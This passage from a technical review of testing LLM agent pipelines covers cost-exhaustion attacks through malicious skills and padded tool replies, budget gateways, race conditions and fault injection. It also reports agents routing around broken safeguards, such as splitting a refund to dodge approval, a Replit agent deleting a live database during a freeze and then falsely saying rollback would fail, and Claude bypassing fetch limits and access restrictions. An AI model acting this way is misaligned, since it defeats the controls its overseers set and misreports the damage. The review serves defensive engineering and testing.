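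The effects measured in a real installation are smaller. For *Clawdrain*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) added a malicious skill, an installable package of instructions, to the agent system OpenClaw and paid for real model calls. The skill required several rounds of fake verification before returning an answer. Input tokens rose to between 2.7 and 16.4 times those of a normal request, depending on the model and the strength of the attack.

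Some models used a short script to generate much of the useless text instead of writing it themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest increase in input, but its output never exceeded 1,273 tokens, so nearly all the extra cost came from rereading its history. About 90% of that input came from the cache. Dong and colleagues calculated costs without cache discounts, so their dollar figures are upper limits. The most expensive case, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost $1.01, compared with $0.19 for a normal request, and didn't produce the right answer.

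Zhang and colleagues studied a tool that the victim has already approved but whose replies an attacker now controls. The replies contain padding and a reason to request the next page. In 243 sessions with six model families, total input reached up to 14,293 times that of the first call. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive honest session, but only nine honest sessions had a price, and they involved a different task.

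| Study | Setting | What the ratio compares | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Simulator | Output tokens under attack and in a normal run | 658 |
| Dong and colleagues | Real OpenClaw installation | Input tokens under attack and in a normal request | 16.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Test program calling real models | All input in a session and the input of its first call | 14,293 |

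These ratios aren't comparable. The last row's ratio would be high even for a legitimate job, since the 20-turn job in the earlier example reads 67.5 times as much as its first call. A team should judge its own tests by the cost per job and the number of jobs one person can start.

Simple attacks can also make a pipeline look safer than it is. In the Zhang study, all nine runs of the simplest attack with Llama 3.3 ended within two turns. An attack that started with small replies and enlarged them later kept the agent running, and total input rose to an average of 386 times the input of the first call, compared with 23 times for the simplest attack. Load tests should therefore include attacks whose replies start at a normal size and grow later.

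In the refund shop, a 50-page delivery note would enter the task record, and every later call would read it. Limiting the length of that field is an easy fix.

### Testing the limits

A turn cap is the simplest limit, but it controls only the number of calls, not their size. If each turn in the earlier example added 20,000 tokens instead of 2,000, the agent would read 3.96 million tokens over the same 20 turns, about seven times as many. Zhou and colleagues found that caps on tokens and tool calls limited the cost of their attack but didn't reliably stop it, because the attack used most of whatever the cap allowed. A team should therefore set the cap at an amount it can afford to lose on every job.

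A check for duplicate calls catches an agent that looks up the same missing order 40 times, but it misses one that rewords its search each time. It can also stop legitimate work, such as repeatedly checking whether a payment has cleared. A better approach is to check for several calls in a row that change nothing in the task record, and to have ordinary code wait for the payment, since it can check the status without calling a model.

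Another option is to shorten the input to later calls. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of handling old tool results, which were to keep them all, delete them, or replace them with short summaries written by ordinary code. On 12 tasks that needed the earlier results, only 2 succeeded with each of two providers when the results were deleted, compared with 10 and 11 when they were summarized. In another set of tasks, keeping everything cost 21 to 36% more than the alternatives. The refund shop could keep just the order number, price, delivery date and earlier refunds from each database reply.

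A money budget limits both the number and the size of calls, but only if it halts the job. If it only sends a warning, the loop runs until somebody reads the message. To check that the budget halts the job, the team sets it to a few cents, starts the script that requests tools endlessly, and sees whether the calls stop.

Spending can exceed a budget if the check runs only after each call. Zhang and colleagues added up the cost after each call and blocked the next one once the total passed $0.10. One simulated attack reached $0.105 because its last call pushed the total over the limit. That overshoot is trivial, but it could be much larger if ten workers share a budget, because all ten can start an expensive call at the same moment while the total is still under the limit.

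*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by reserving tokens before each call. All calls go through a gateway, a program outside the agent's control. It counts the tokens in the request, adds the maximum reply length, and reserves that amount. If the budget can't cover it, the gateway doesn't send the request. After the call, the gateway deducts the tokens actually used and returns the rest to the budget. Total use can't exceed the budget as long as the provider enforces the maximum reply length.

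Reservations mean that a job needs a larger token budget than it will use. Suppose a job uses 50,000 tokens in total, and its last call reserves 16,000 for the reply but uses only 500 of them. The budget must be at least 65,500, or the gateway will reject that last call even though the job is legitimate.

Chen and colleagues' system divides a task into fixed steps and gives each step one budget, based on the high end of what honest jobs needed in past records. The agent doesn't get a new budget if it is restarted or renamed. The next step opens only after the gateway's host program checks the real state of the business system, such as an order record. The shop's refunds suit this approach because the shop already has an order database to check against. The approach would be harder to apply to open-ended research, where no database shows whether a step is complete.

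Teams can't count on tool suppliers to provide these limits. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 public repositories for tool servers and related connection software. Only 17 had any such safeguard, and just one limited cost. The maintainers of a widely used toolkit for connecting tools told the researchers that the application running the agent should control what goes back into the model.

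### When honest jobs reach a limit

Strict limits can stop legitimate work. When Zhang and colleagues set a cap of five tool turns in a row, it interrupted all 60 of their legitimate workflows, which needed 8 to 12 steps. It interrupted none once they applied it only when the history was also growing abnormally, but this result is weaker than it looks because they used the same workflows to design the new rule. A $0.10 budget still stopped 7 of the 60.

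In another test, a fixed $0.10 budget let 13 of 24 tasks finish. It interrupted nine others, all after the agent had reached nine of its ten milestones, so the shop would have paid for almost the whole job and got nothing. A second policy raised the limit to $0.13 and then $0.16 when ordinary code confirmed that the job had made progress, and 22 tasks finished. The experiment can't separate the effect of the progress checks from that of the extra money. Tying budget increases to progress still makes sense, because a loop that achieves nothing never triggers them.

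The evidence from *Bounded Autonomy* is more encouraging for legitimate jobs. Chen and colleagues ran 127 test tasks, mostly customer service, with and without their controls. Without an attack, the success rate stayed at 76% with one model and rose from 83% to 86% with the other, a difference of only a few tasks. When a tool returned half a megabyte of repeated text, the controls cut token use by 76.9%, and success fell by three percentage points. Against fake timeouts, they cut token use by only 5.1%.

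Limits can also help an attacker who wants to cause disruption. In the most intense version of an attack that repeatedly added text to the history, the system with controls used 22.5% fewer tokens but completed only 43% of customers' tasks, compared with 57% for the system without controls.

Chen and colleagues reserve 10% of the total budget for recovery after a halt. This pool allows up to three attempts per task and cannot be refilled. Each attempt starts with a fresh history rebuilt from facts the host has verified, which leaves out most of the attacker's padding. Under the three attacks, the task success rate was between 21 and 31% without recovery and between 55 and 64% with it.

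The refund shop can use simpler measures to keep one person's emails from stopping everybody's refunds. After the reader agent extracts the order number, ordinary code can look it up and, if it doesn't exist, send a standard reply asking for the right one. This prevents the endless lookup without needing a limit. Each real order gets its own spending budget, which all jobs about that order share. A job that reaches its limit goes to staff with its record intact.

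The shop still needs a daily cap in case the other limits fail, but an attacker could use up a single shared cap early in the day. Reserving most of it for jobs with a valid order would protect genuine customers. Strangers can still make the shop pay to read their emails. At $3 per million tokens, using 8,000 tokens to read an email costs 2.4 cents, so 10,000 junk emails cost $240. The shop can bear that loss and could reduce it by limiting the number of emails per address, although attackers can easily get new addresses. The staff queue also needs to put valid orders first, since every halted job adds to it.

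The team should also test where a job halts when its budget runs out. If that happens after the payment tool has sent the money but before the worker has recorded it, whoever resumes the job may pay again. The orchestrator should therefore check the budget before the payment step and reserve enough to record the payment.

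## State tests: races, retries and recovery

State tests make a pipeline's steps overlap, repeat or stop halfway, then compare its records with what it did. For example, a test might make a job run out of budget after it pays a refund but before it records the payment. Failures can also happen without an interruption when two jobs work on the same order at about the same time.

### Four state flaws in the refund shop

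A stale read happens when an agent acts on a value that has changed since the agent read it. For example, the lookup agent notes "no earlier refunds" in the task record. An employee then refunds the customer by phone, and the refund agent pays again because the record still shows no refund.

A lost update happens when two workers read the same record, change their own copies and save the whole record, so the later save erases the earlier change. For example, one worker saves a customer's message that a replacement kettle has arrived, then another adds a delivery date to its older copy and saves that, erasing the message.

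A time-of-check to time-of-use flaw is a stale read in which the system relies on an outdated permission to act, as when the $140 approval leads to a $1,400 payment.

A duplicate effect is an action that happens twice when the job called for it once. For example, a payment service sends money but its reply gets lost, so the worker tries again and the service sends the money a second time.

### Two workers and one $80 balance

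Suppose an order has $80 left to refund and the customer emails about it twice. Workers A and B pick up one email each. Each worker reads the balance, has the refund agent decide, and pays. The six steps could happen like this:

| Step | Worker A | Worker B | True balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $80 | | $80 |
| 2 | | Reads $80 | $80 |
| 3 | Decides to refund $80 | | $80 |
| 4 | | Decides to refund $80 | $80 |
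| 5 | Pays $80 | | $0 |
| 6 | | Pays $80 | −$80 |

If two workers both read an $80 balance and each pays out $80, the shop has paid $160. If each worker then saves the balance it calculated, $80 minus $80, the database shows $0 and looks correct. The second payment appears only in the payment log, so a test has to compare the log with the database.

Each worker's own steps always come in the same sequence. The number of possible orders is therefore the number of ways to choose which three of the six places belong to worker A:

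6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

The shop avoids paying twice only if one worker pays before the other reads. Since reading is each worker's first step and paying is the last, one worker must finish before the other starts. That happens in two of the 20 possible orders, and in the other 18 the shop pays twice.

The possible orderings of the steps aren't equally likely, so the chance of a double payment isn't 90%. It depends on the time between reading and paying. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts model calls at seconds to minutes and simple tool calls at milliseconds. Suppose the second worker starts at a random moment in the ten minutes after the first. If ordinary code reads and pays within 10 milliseconds, the two jobs overlap about once in 60,000 times. If a model spends 20 seconds deciding, they overlap about once in 30. A refund that waits for staff approval can leave hours between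 reading and paying.

Reading the balance again just before paying does not fix the race. Each worker then has four steps, and in 40 of the 70 possible orders, both finish the second check before either pays, so both pay. The gap between the second check and the payment is now very short, so the failure becomes rare and testers are less likely to find it by chance.

A better repair uses a single database operation that subtracts $80 from the refundable balance only if at least $80 remains. The database applies such operations to the same order one at a time, so only one worker succeeds, and only that worker calls the payment service. Each of the 20 orders then gets one refund. This prevents the double refund that the payment-tool checks from the design analysis still allowed.

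### Forcing the bad order

A reviewer can force a race in a test copy by pausing worker A right after it reads the balance, letting worker B run from start to finish, and then resuming worker A. The reviewer can also replace the model with a script that always chooses a refund, so each ordering takes one quick run and gives the same result every time.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested a method that checks a record and then writes to it as a separate step. When they forced a harmful change between the two steps, the unsafe write went through every time. When they left the timing to chance, with up to 16 other programs changing records, the method made unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. A team that tested only with heavy traffic could easily have missed the flaw.

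### How often agents' plans leave a gap

The race above needs two jobs, but a single agent is also vulnerable to races if anything else can change the data it uses. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark of 66 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing set of simulated banking, chat, travel and office work. They kept tasks with at least two tool calls and reviewed each one to see whether a later call relied on something an earlier call had read. In 56 of the 66, a change between the calls could do harm. The count doesn't measure how often such a change would happen.

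They then tried three defences with GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor halted pairs of tool calls that a model had labelled as risky from the tools' descriptions. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those the agent planned itself.
- Fusing two risky calls into one tool cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

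Together, the defences reduced the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why only 12% of runs counted as vulnerable when 55 of the 66 plans did. The clearest result is the shorter gap between the check and the action, which comes from no longer running the model between them. But a fused tool that makes two separate calls still leaves 70 milliseconds in which another worker can act. An attacker who can trigger many attempts may need only one to fall within that gap, so the check and the action still have to be a single database operation.

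### Which changes should block a payment

A guard that blocks a refund after any change to the order will also block correct refunds. The agent's refund is still right if staff add a note about the weather while the agent is processing the order, but not if they add a refund themselves.

Zheng and colleagues measured this difference for guards that act at the moment of the write. They paired harmful changes with harmless ones across 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role, and ran them on a PostgreSQL database. They tested each method on 1,600 harmful and 1,600 harmless changes.

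| Method | What blocks the write | Harmless changes blocked | Harmful changes let through | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check first, write separately | A failed check before the write | 0% | 100% | 0.30 ms |
| Global guard | Any tracked change in the system | 100% | 0% | 0.13 ms |
| Version guard | Any change to the record the agent read | 80% | 0% | 0.10 ms |
| Condition guard | A condition that the action needs is no longer true | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |

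A version guard gives each record a number that increases with every change, and it allows an agent's write only if the number hasn't changed since the agent read the record. The 80% figure depends on the mix of changes in the test, so a shop whose staff rarely edit orders would have fewer blocked writes.

The condition guard has the best results in the table, but it checks only the conditions its builders wrote down. In tests with five hazards outside those conditions, such as an approval that expired in the meantime, it let all five through in every trial. The version guard caught the three that changed the record itself. Using both seems reasonable for a payment, since a needless block only means checking the order again.

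Version checks were also safer when ordinary code, rather than the model, supplied the version number. When the model had to repeat the number in its request, 4.9% of decisions in a replay of model-written requests led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its requests, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen, and some of these wrong numbers matched the record's new version. When ordinary code kept the number from the original read, no unsafe writes got through.

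Conditions that involve several tables need extra care. The researchers tested a deletion that was safe only if no other record referred to the file. The delete operation included that check, but the database still deleted the file in all 100 trials where another program was adding a reference at the same moment. This happened because the check used a view of the data from before the reference was saved. The refund shop has the same problem if it stores each refund as a separate row and adds them up. The fix is for every program to lock the main record before it checks or adds anything. Locking prevented all the unsafe deletions and raised the median deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

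A blocked agent may try again. When Zheng and colleagues told agents only that the version had changed and gave them a possibly outdated copy, the agents repeated the unsafe action after 48.2% of blocks. When the message included the failed condition and its current value, the figure fell to 1.6%. The guard has to block repeats either way, but a clear message avoids some wasted attempts. The models tested were all small and ran locally, and larger models may react differently.

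### Locks, restarts or the model's judgement

These guards run in about a millisecond or less, after the model has decided. Researchers disagree about longer jobs, where several agents spend minutes reading and changing shared work.

Databases have two standard ways to handle races. With a lock, an agent reserves a record and the other agents wait. With version checks, agents work without waiting, but an agent starts again if its inputs have changed by the time it finishes. Yang and colleagues argue that builders of multi-agent systems should choose such controls deliberately instead of hoping that agents will coordinate. They also concede that neither method fits these systems well. A lock blocks other agents while a model runs, and a restart discards minutes of paid work.

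Yang and colleagues argue against relying on better models to resolve these conflicts by talking to each other, because conflicts become almost certain as agents multiply and nobody can audit a coordination rule hidden in a model's weights. They cite a coding experiment in which agents with separate workspaces solved 63.3% of tasks, a single agent solved 57.2%, and agents sharing one workspace solved 55.5%. Their estimate of how much these conflicts matter overall is weaker. They attribute a broad category of failures, misalignment between agents, to stale reads and inconsistent state, although the people who defined that category did not sort failures by timing.

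*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses both the model and ordinary code to handle conflicts between agents. It ranks the agents before they start. If a lower-ranked agent changes something that a higher-ranked one has already read, the system notifies the higher-ranked agent. That agent's model judges whether its plan still holds and repairs only the affected steps. If changes land in the wrong order, ordinary code undoes them and reapplies them in the right order.

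In one example, an agent repairs services that run a faulty software version while another sets up a trial copy of one of those services. The second agent reads the version before the repair, and the first agent lists the services before the copy exists, so both report success but the copy runs the faulty version. With CoAgent, the second agent gets a notice, changes one setting and keeps the rest of its work.

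The researchers built ten pairs of tasks that were bound to conflict and ran each pair ten times under each method:

| Method | Speed, compared with one agent at a time | Tokens, compared with one agent at a time | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | About the same | 87% of runs ended in a wrong state |
| Locks | 1.04 times | Substantially more | 0.81 deadlocks per run, in which agents wait for each other's locks |
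| Version check and restart | 0.93 times | 1.83 times | 0.95 restarts per run |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | Agents misjudged a notice in 5% of runs |

A 5% error rate may be fine for edits that someone can reverse, but it is far too high for payments, and Lyu and colleagues don't rely on the model for those. CoAgent marks a payment as impossible to undo and holds it back until every lower-ranked agent has finished. It would be much simpler for the refund shop to reserve the money with a database operation.

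*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) takes the classical approach and adds computer-checked proofs. In a stale generation, a value changes while a model is still writing its answer from the old one. Khan proves that a detector reports this fault exactly as the formal definition requires, and that locks and full version checks prevent it. The three deployed versions of the system have proofs only for stale generations. For other faults, such as tool effects that finish out of order, the proofs cover models of a system or small test programs. They also assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input, which an ordinary pipeline doesn't guarantee.

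Khan tested three workloads with GPT-4o, running 100 sessions for each method. Without protection, stale generations appeared in every session of an editing task, 33% of sessions of a ticket-handling task, and no sessions of a strictly sequential task. These rates largely reflect how the tasks were designed. Locks eliminated stale generations in all three workloads. A version check still left them in 3% of ticket-handling sessions, because it didn't cover agents that read a record and passed on a conclusion without writing anything. Reviewers should look for the same gap wherever one agent acts on another's advice.

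Token overhead was lower than Lyu and colleagues' results would suggest. Version checks added about 8% to the tokens on one workload and nothing measurable on the others. Locks raised token use on the ticket task to 1.6 times the unprotected level with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both methods discarded the reviewer's update in every session of the editing task, and nobody redid that work, which may account for part of the saving. In a separate test with heavier conflict, each restart required roughly one repeated model response. That is compatible with the 1.83 in the table, because Lyu and colleagues' tasks forced a restart in nearly every run.

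Version checks also depend on knowing what an agent has read. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes software that infers this from the agents' web requests. Without its check, 590 of 639 saves relied on differing views of the shared data, and with it none of 638 did. But within a single step, the software detected only 26.1% of what the agents drew on. The check also increased contradictions when all the agents wrote to one shared text. With it, the text contradicted itself in every trial, compared with 85.6% of trials without it, because the software kept all the agents' incompatible contributions.

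A refund is an easy case in this dispute because a single database condition can check whether there is money left to refund. The shop can let the model run without a lock, then check the condition when it issues the refund. The model's judgement is more useful for shared documents and code, where no simple condition defines a conflict.

### A crash between paying and recording

A worker that crashes after paying but before writing "paid" in the task record causes the same double payment as a budget that runs out at that point. Reversing the two steps doesn't help, because if the worker writes "paid" first and crashes before paying, the customer gets nothing and the record shows that the job is done.

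The solution is to make actions idempotent, which means they have the same effect whether the pipeline carries them out once or several times. Setting a job's status to "closed" is already idempotent, but paying $80 is idempotent only if the payment service can detect a repeated request. Many services do this with an idempotency key, a unique reference that the caller sends with the original request and again with any retry. If the service has already processed a request with that key, it returns the original result without making another payment.

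The shop's worker could then proceed as follows:

1. In one database operation, it reserves the $80 and saves the status "payment pending", the amount and the key.
2. It calls the payment service with that key.
3. It saves the status "paid".

If the worker crashes after step 1 or step 2, its replacement finds the pending payment and resends the same request without calling a model.

Keys can fail to prevent duplicate refunds in several ways. The retry code may create a new key for every attempt. A restarted job may ask the model to decide again, get $75 instead of $80, and build a new key from the new amount. Two emails about the same cracked kettle may produce two keys. The key should therefore come from the order and the item, and the worker should save the decision before acting on it. The team also needs to know how long the payment service stores keys, since a job can wait days for approval.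 A key can't detect a refund that staff made by phone without one, so the balance check is still necessary.

For tools that don't accept keys, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tests software that checks whether an action has already taken effect before allowing a retry. Agents that simply retried often repeated actions that had already succeeded, and checking first significantly reduced duplicates in every setting. But if the first payment is still in transit when the worker checks, the worker finds nothing and pays again. A tool without keys therefore needs a waiting period before the check, or a person to settle the unclear cases. The retry limit already recommended under load tests to control cost also limits how many duplicates one fault can cause.

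### Rollbacks and approvals that outlive their job

After a failed job, the orchestrator may restore the task record to an earlier copy. That doesn't undo an email or a payment that has already been sent, and it may not remove a note about kettles that the refund agent saved to its memory. If the note stays, the agent can still use it in the next job, even though the task record has been restored.

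In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) write that a full rollback has to cover the outside environment, the conversation, the session history, long-term memory, and the cache on the server that runs the model. The cache is easy to forget, but they cite an experiment in which cached state from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the deleted text. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. They expect the problem mainly where a server keeps a session open across the failure.

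Restarts can also cause a pipeline to use one approval more than once. A pipeline might protect payments with single-use tokens but issue a new token each time a job restarts. A job that restarts twice can then make three payments on one staff approval, even though each token is used only once. To prevent this, the pipeline has to count how often each approval has been used and keep that count in storage that a rollback doesn't reset.

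Shah and Kathrotia propose a record for every point where state moves, such as a memory write, an action or a rollback. Each record identifies the source of the content, who authorised the step, which approval it used and how many times the pipeline has used that approval. For a rollback, it also identifies the saved copy of each store. They tested this on 120 normal runs and 120 with planted faults, including approvals replayed after a rollback:

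| What the system recorded | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard activity logs | 23.3% | 35% | 10.8% |
| Every transfer of state | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The researchers designed both the faults and the records meant to reveal them, so the 98.3% is probably optimistic. The low figures are more useful to a team that relies on ordinary logs, which lack the fields needed to spot a reused approval. The extra records add little overhead. Each takes up about 524 bytes, and a typical check that doesn't call a model takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

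### When an agent works around a broken safeguard

Agents often recover from a failed tool by finding another way to finish the job. Suppose the shop's approval screen is down when a customer asks for a $140 refund. The refund agent might issue two refunds of $70, each below the $100 approval threshold. The customer would be satisfied and the job would close normally, even though nobody had approved the refund.

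Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, studied this kind of failure with seven models and 12 tasks. Each task required a safeguard, such as backing up a file before editing it or scanning a document before uploading it. The researchers did 756 runs, covering each task under normal conditions, with failures placed at random, and with failures aimed at the safeguard. They judged the results from the files, uploads and database queries rather than the agents' own reports.

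After a failure, agents dropped the safeguard in 41 of 249 runs with targeted failures and 9 of 247 with random ones. They still completed the task in 39 of those 50 runs, so a test that checked only task completion would have missed most of the dropped safeguards. Agents also skipped safeguards in 33.5% of runs without any failure, so a team needs to know that baseline before attributing dropped safeguards to recovery.

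Some models dropped the safeguard more often when it could fail repeatedly. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped it in 7 of 36 runs when it could fail once and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times, while Qwen Plus showed no such trend. Clearer information didn't reliably help. In 68 runs, agents kept planning unprotected actions after a verification tool had correctly reported that the safeguard hadn't worked.

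The researchers' defence, ARGUS, attaches the requirement to the action. Code outside the model refuses an upload without evidence that this exact file was scanned, whichever route the agent took. Agents without the defence lost protection 97 times, and agents with it never did in 576 scheduled runs. Any working gate should achieve that, so its effect on legitimate work is more interesting. When the safeguard failed in tests with GPT-4o mini, 9 of 35 tasks finished under a gate that only blocked, and 21 of 33 finished safely under one that also suggested a permitted alternative. In the shop, the payment tool could count all refunds on an order towards the $100 threshold and send the job to a member of staff when the screen is down.

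ARGUS also ties an approval to the details of the approved action. In a scripted payment test, changing a fee from 20 to 21 cancelled the earlier approval, even though the new fee was within the allowed limit. The same rule would stop the $1,400 refund. An approver's authority can also change, for example if they leave the company while a job is waiting. A version of ARGUS that checked authority only at the start stopped none of 112 scripted actions whose authority had lapsed or could no longer be confirmed, while a version that checked again at each action stopped all of them.

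### Injecting faults on purpose

To test recovery, a team has to cause failures. Teams usually do this between the agent and its tools, where a small program can delay, change or drop a reply without changing the agent. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes such a program for the Model Context Protocol. The program reads each tool call, decides whether to inject a fault, alters the reply or its timing, and logs what it did. A fixed random seed repeats the same faults on the next run, so the team can tell whether a repair worked.

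*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tests competing recovery methods under matching fault schedules, using seven kinds of fault, including timeouts, partial replies and outdated context. The fault rate applies to each tool step, so longer jobs encounter more faults. If each step independently fails 10% of the time, 41% of five-step jobs and 65% of ten-step jobs encounter at least one fault. Teams need to allow for this when comparing short jobs with long ones.

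Agents handle obvious faults better than subtle ones. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent set-ups with 12 kinds of fault. The set-ups averaged 9.2 out of 10 on faults in running a tool, such as errors, but only about 4.8 on faults in the quality of the data. An agent can detect a failure from a "service unavailable" reply, but nothing in a reply containing last month's price shows that the price is out of date. Fault tests should include replies that are well-formed and plausible but false. The shop's payment check should also read the price directly from the database.

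### Tests a team can run

These tests use a copy of the pipeline with the payment service in test mode. A fixed script can replace the model unless otherwise noted. After each test, the team compares the payment log with the order database to check that refunds do not exceed what the order allows and that every payment has one matching record.

1. **Double refund.** Pause one worker after it reads the balance, let a second worker finish the same refund, then release the first. The log should show one payment.
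2. **Late pause.** Repeat the test with the pause between the final check and the payment. This catches repairs that only narrowed the gap.
3. **Lost update.** Have two workers load the same task record, change different fields and save. Both changes should survive, or the second save should fail with a clear message.
4. **Changed approval.** Approve $140, change the amount, the order or the recipient, and resume the job. The payment should stop each time.
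5. **Harmless change.** Approve $140, add an unrelated note and resume. Count how many honest refunds the guard blocks.
6. **Crash at every step.** Stop the worker just before and just after each database write and tool call, then restart the job. The customer should get exactly one refund.
7. **Lost reply.** Let the payment service pay but hide its reply until the worker times out. Check that the retry sends the same key.
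8. **Second opinion.** Crash the job after it saves its decision, and have the script choose a different amount on restart. The worker should use the saved amount.
9. **Reused approval.** Restart an approved job three times and restore its record from a copy in between. The approval should work once.
10. **Full rollback.** Cancel a job after the agent has saved a memory note. Start a new job and look for the note in its prompt.
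11. **Broken safeguard.** With the real model, take the approval screen offline once, then three times in a row. Look for split payments and other detours, and compare the results with runs in which the screen works.
12. **Plausible lie.** With the real model, have the lookup tool return an old price or another customer's order. Check whether anything outside the model notices before the money leaves.

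## The record of deployed systems: incidents, bug reports and surveys

Tests reveal only the failures a team thinks to cause. Incident reports, bug trackers and surveys cover unplanned failures, but they often lack the details a reviewer most needs.

### An accounting agent with no spending limit

An agent at a financial-services company ran up the $50,000 bill in the title of Pogorelec's article. Mandiant's September 2026 report includes the case, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes it in detail. The agent's job was to reconcile anomalies in the company's accounting ledger, and it could read and write the live billing databases.

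The agent came across a corrupted null value, an empty field where the software expected data. The tool it called to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to fix the record. With no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 API calls (requests to other software) in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

| What happened | Missing control |
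|---|---|
| The agent received a malformed record | A check in ordinary code that sets such records aside |
| A tool failed and the agent tried again | A rule that passes the record to a person after a few failures |
| The loop made over 15,000 calls | A budget and a rate limit that code checks before each call |
| The loop disrupted live transactions | Permission to propose corrections only, with a separate check before anything changes |

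Churchill recommends all of these except the first, which is standard practice in data processing and would probably have been the cheapest.

The agent made more than four calls a second at an average of about $3.30 each, so the company was losing over $800 a minute. If someone had taken ten minutes to respond to an alert, the delay would have cost more than $8,000. An agent that waits for each reply before choosing its next step would rarely make calls that fast, so the loop probably had many running at once.

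A fault test that gave the agent an empty field and a broken tool could well have exposed this loop in minutes. Churchill argues that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the flaw, because it involved nothing adversarial, and that is true of attack trials. The refund shop's endless lookup is nearly the same flaw.

### A deleted production database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no changes during a freeze, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data.

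The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, so nothing outside the model enforced it. The agent also had access to the live database, although it could have built the application on a test copy. In response, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and live databases. This removes the agent's access to the live database during development, which a more forceful instruction would not have done.

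The agent's false statement about the rollback could have done more lasting damage than the deletion if Lemkin had believed it. A recovery plan should therefore include where the backups are and how staff can restore them without asking the agent. The agent also said it had "panicked", but an investigator would learn more from the database logs and the agent's permissions.

### Agents that worked around restrictions

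Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its model Claude:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

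Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It left out the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the cases described in detail arose during ordinary work such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. In most of them, Claude couldn't finish the task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

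The first missing control was often a clear boundary for the task. Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures if the tasks had specified the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. It also relies on training and automatic classifiers because, it notes, people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

The next missing control was a barrier between the agent and the outside world. If the agent practices on a copy of a website, the forms it submits can't mislead anyone. When the work needs the real site, code could hold every submission until a person approves it. In the link-shortening case, the fetch tool has to check where a link leads, because a short link can hide the real destination if the tool checks only the address the agent supplies.

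Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This is sensible for tests, but a company whose agents have to use the web can't do the same.

### A poisoned package and a stolen key

Mandiant also investigated a break-in at a software-as-a-service company. An attacker hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant, and the assistant recommended a third-party package that the attacker had poisoned. After the recommendation was accepted, the attacker installed credential-stealing software and collected GitHub access tokens. Next, the attacker released a worm into about 100 of the company's code repositories, where it stole passwords and source code. The attacker then poisoned a package under the company's name, and another employee downloaded it.

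Mandiant recommends a control for each of the early steps. It advises having code check every package that an AI recommends against an approved list and a cryptographic checksum, which reveals whether a file has changed. It also advises preventing developers' tools from reading long-lived tokens and routing all downloads through an internal store. The last infection is harder to prevent because the package came from a source that employees had good reason to trust. In that case, an approved list would help only if it named exact versions.

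Apart from the assistant's recommendation, most of this attack would have been familiar before AI agents existed. This fits Mandiant's earlier report from March 2026, which found that the most pressing problems were rarely new kinds of attack specific to AI.

Theft of model access is similar. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes criminals who use stolen credentials to run language models at the victim's expense. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases. The victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies on several continents.

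If the refund shop's spending limits are in its orchestrator, a thief who has the shop's model key can bypass them by calling the provider directly. The shop therefore also needs a hard limit on its account with the provider.

### What studies of many failures count

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues, contains a widely cited taxonomy of multi-agent failures. The researchers studied records of about 150 runs in which multi-agent frameworks attempted benchmark tasks, and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor design or specification, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the finished work.

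Their annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The share of failures in each group changed between versions of the paper, which may be why later papers quote different figures. The runs were laboratory exercises, mostly in coding and mathematics, so the shares don't show what goes wrong in live businesses.

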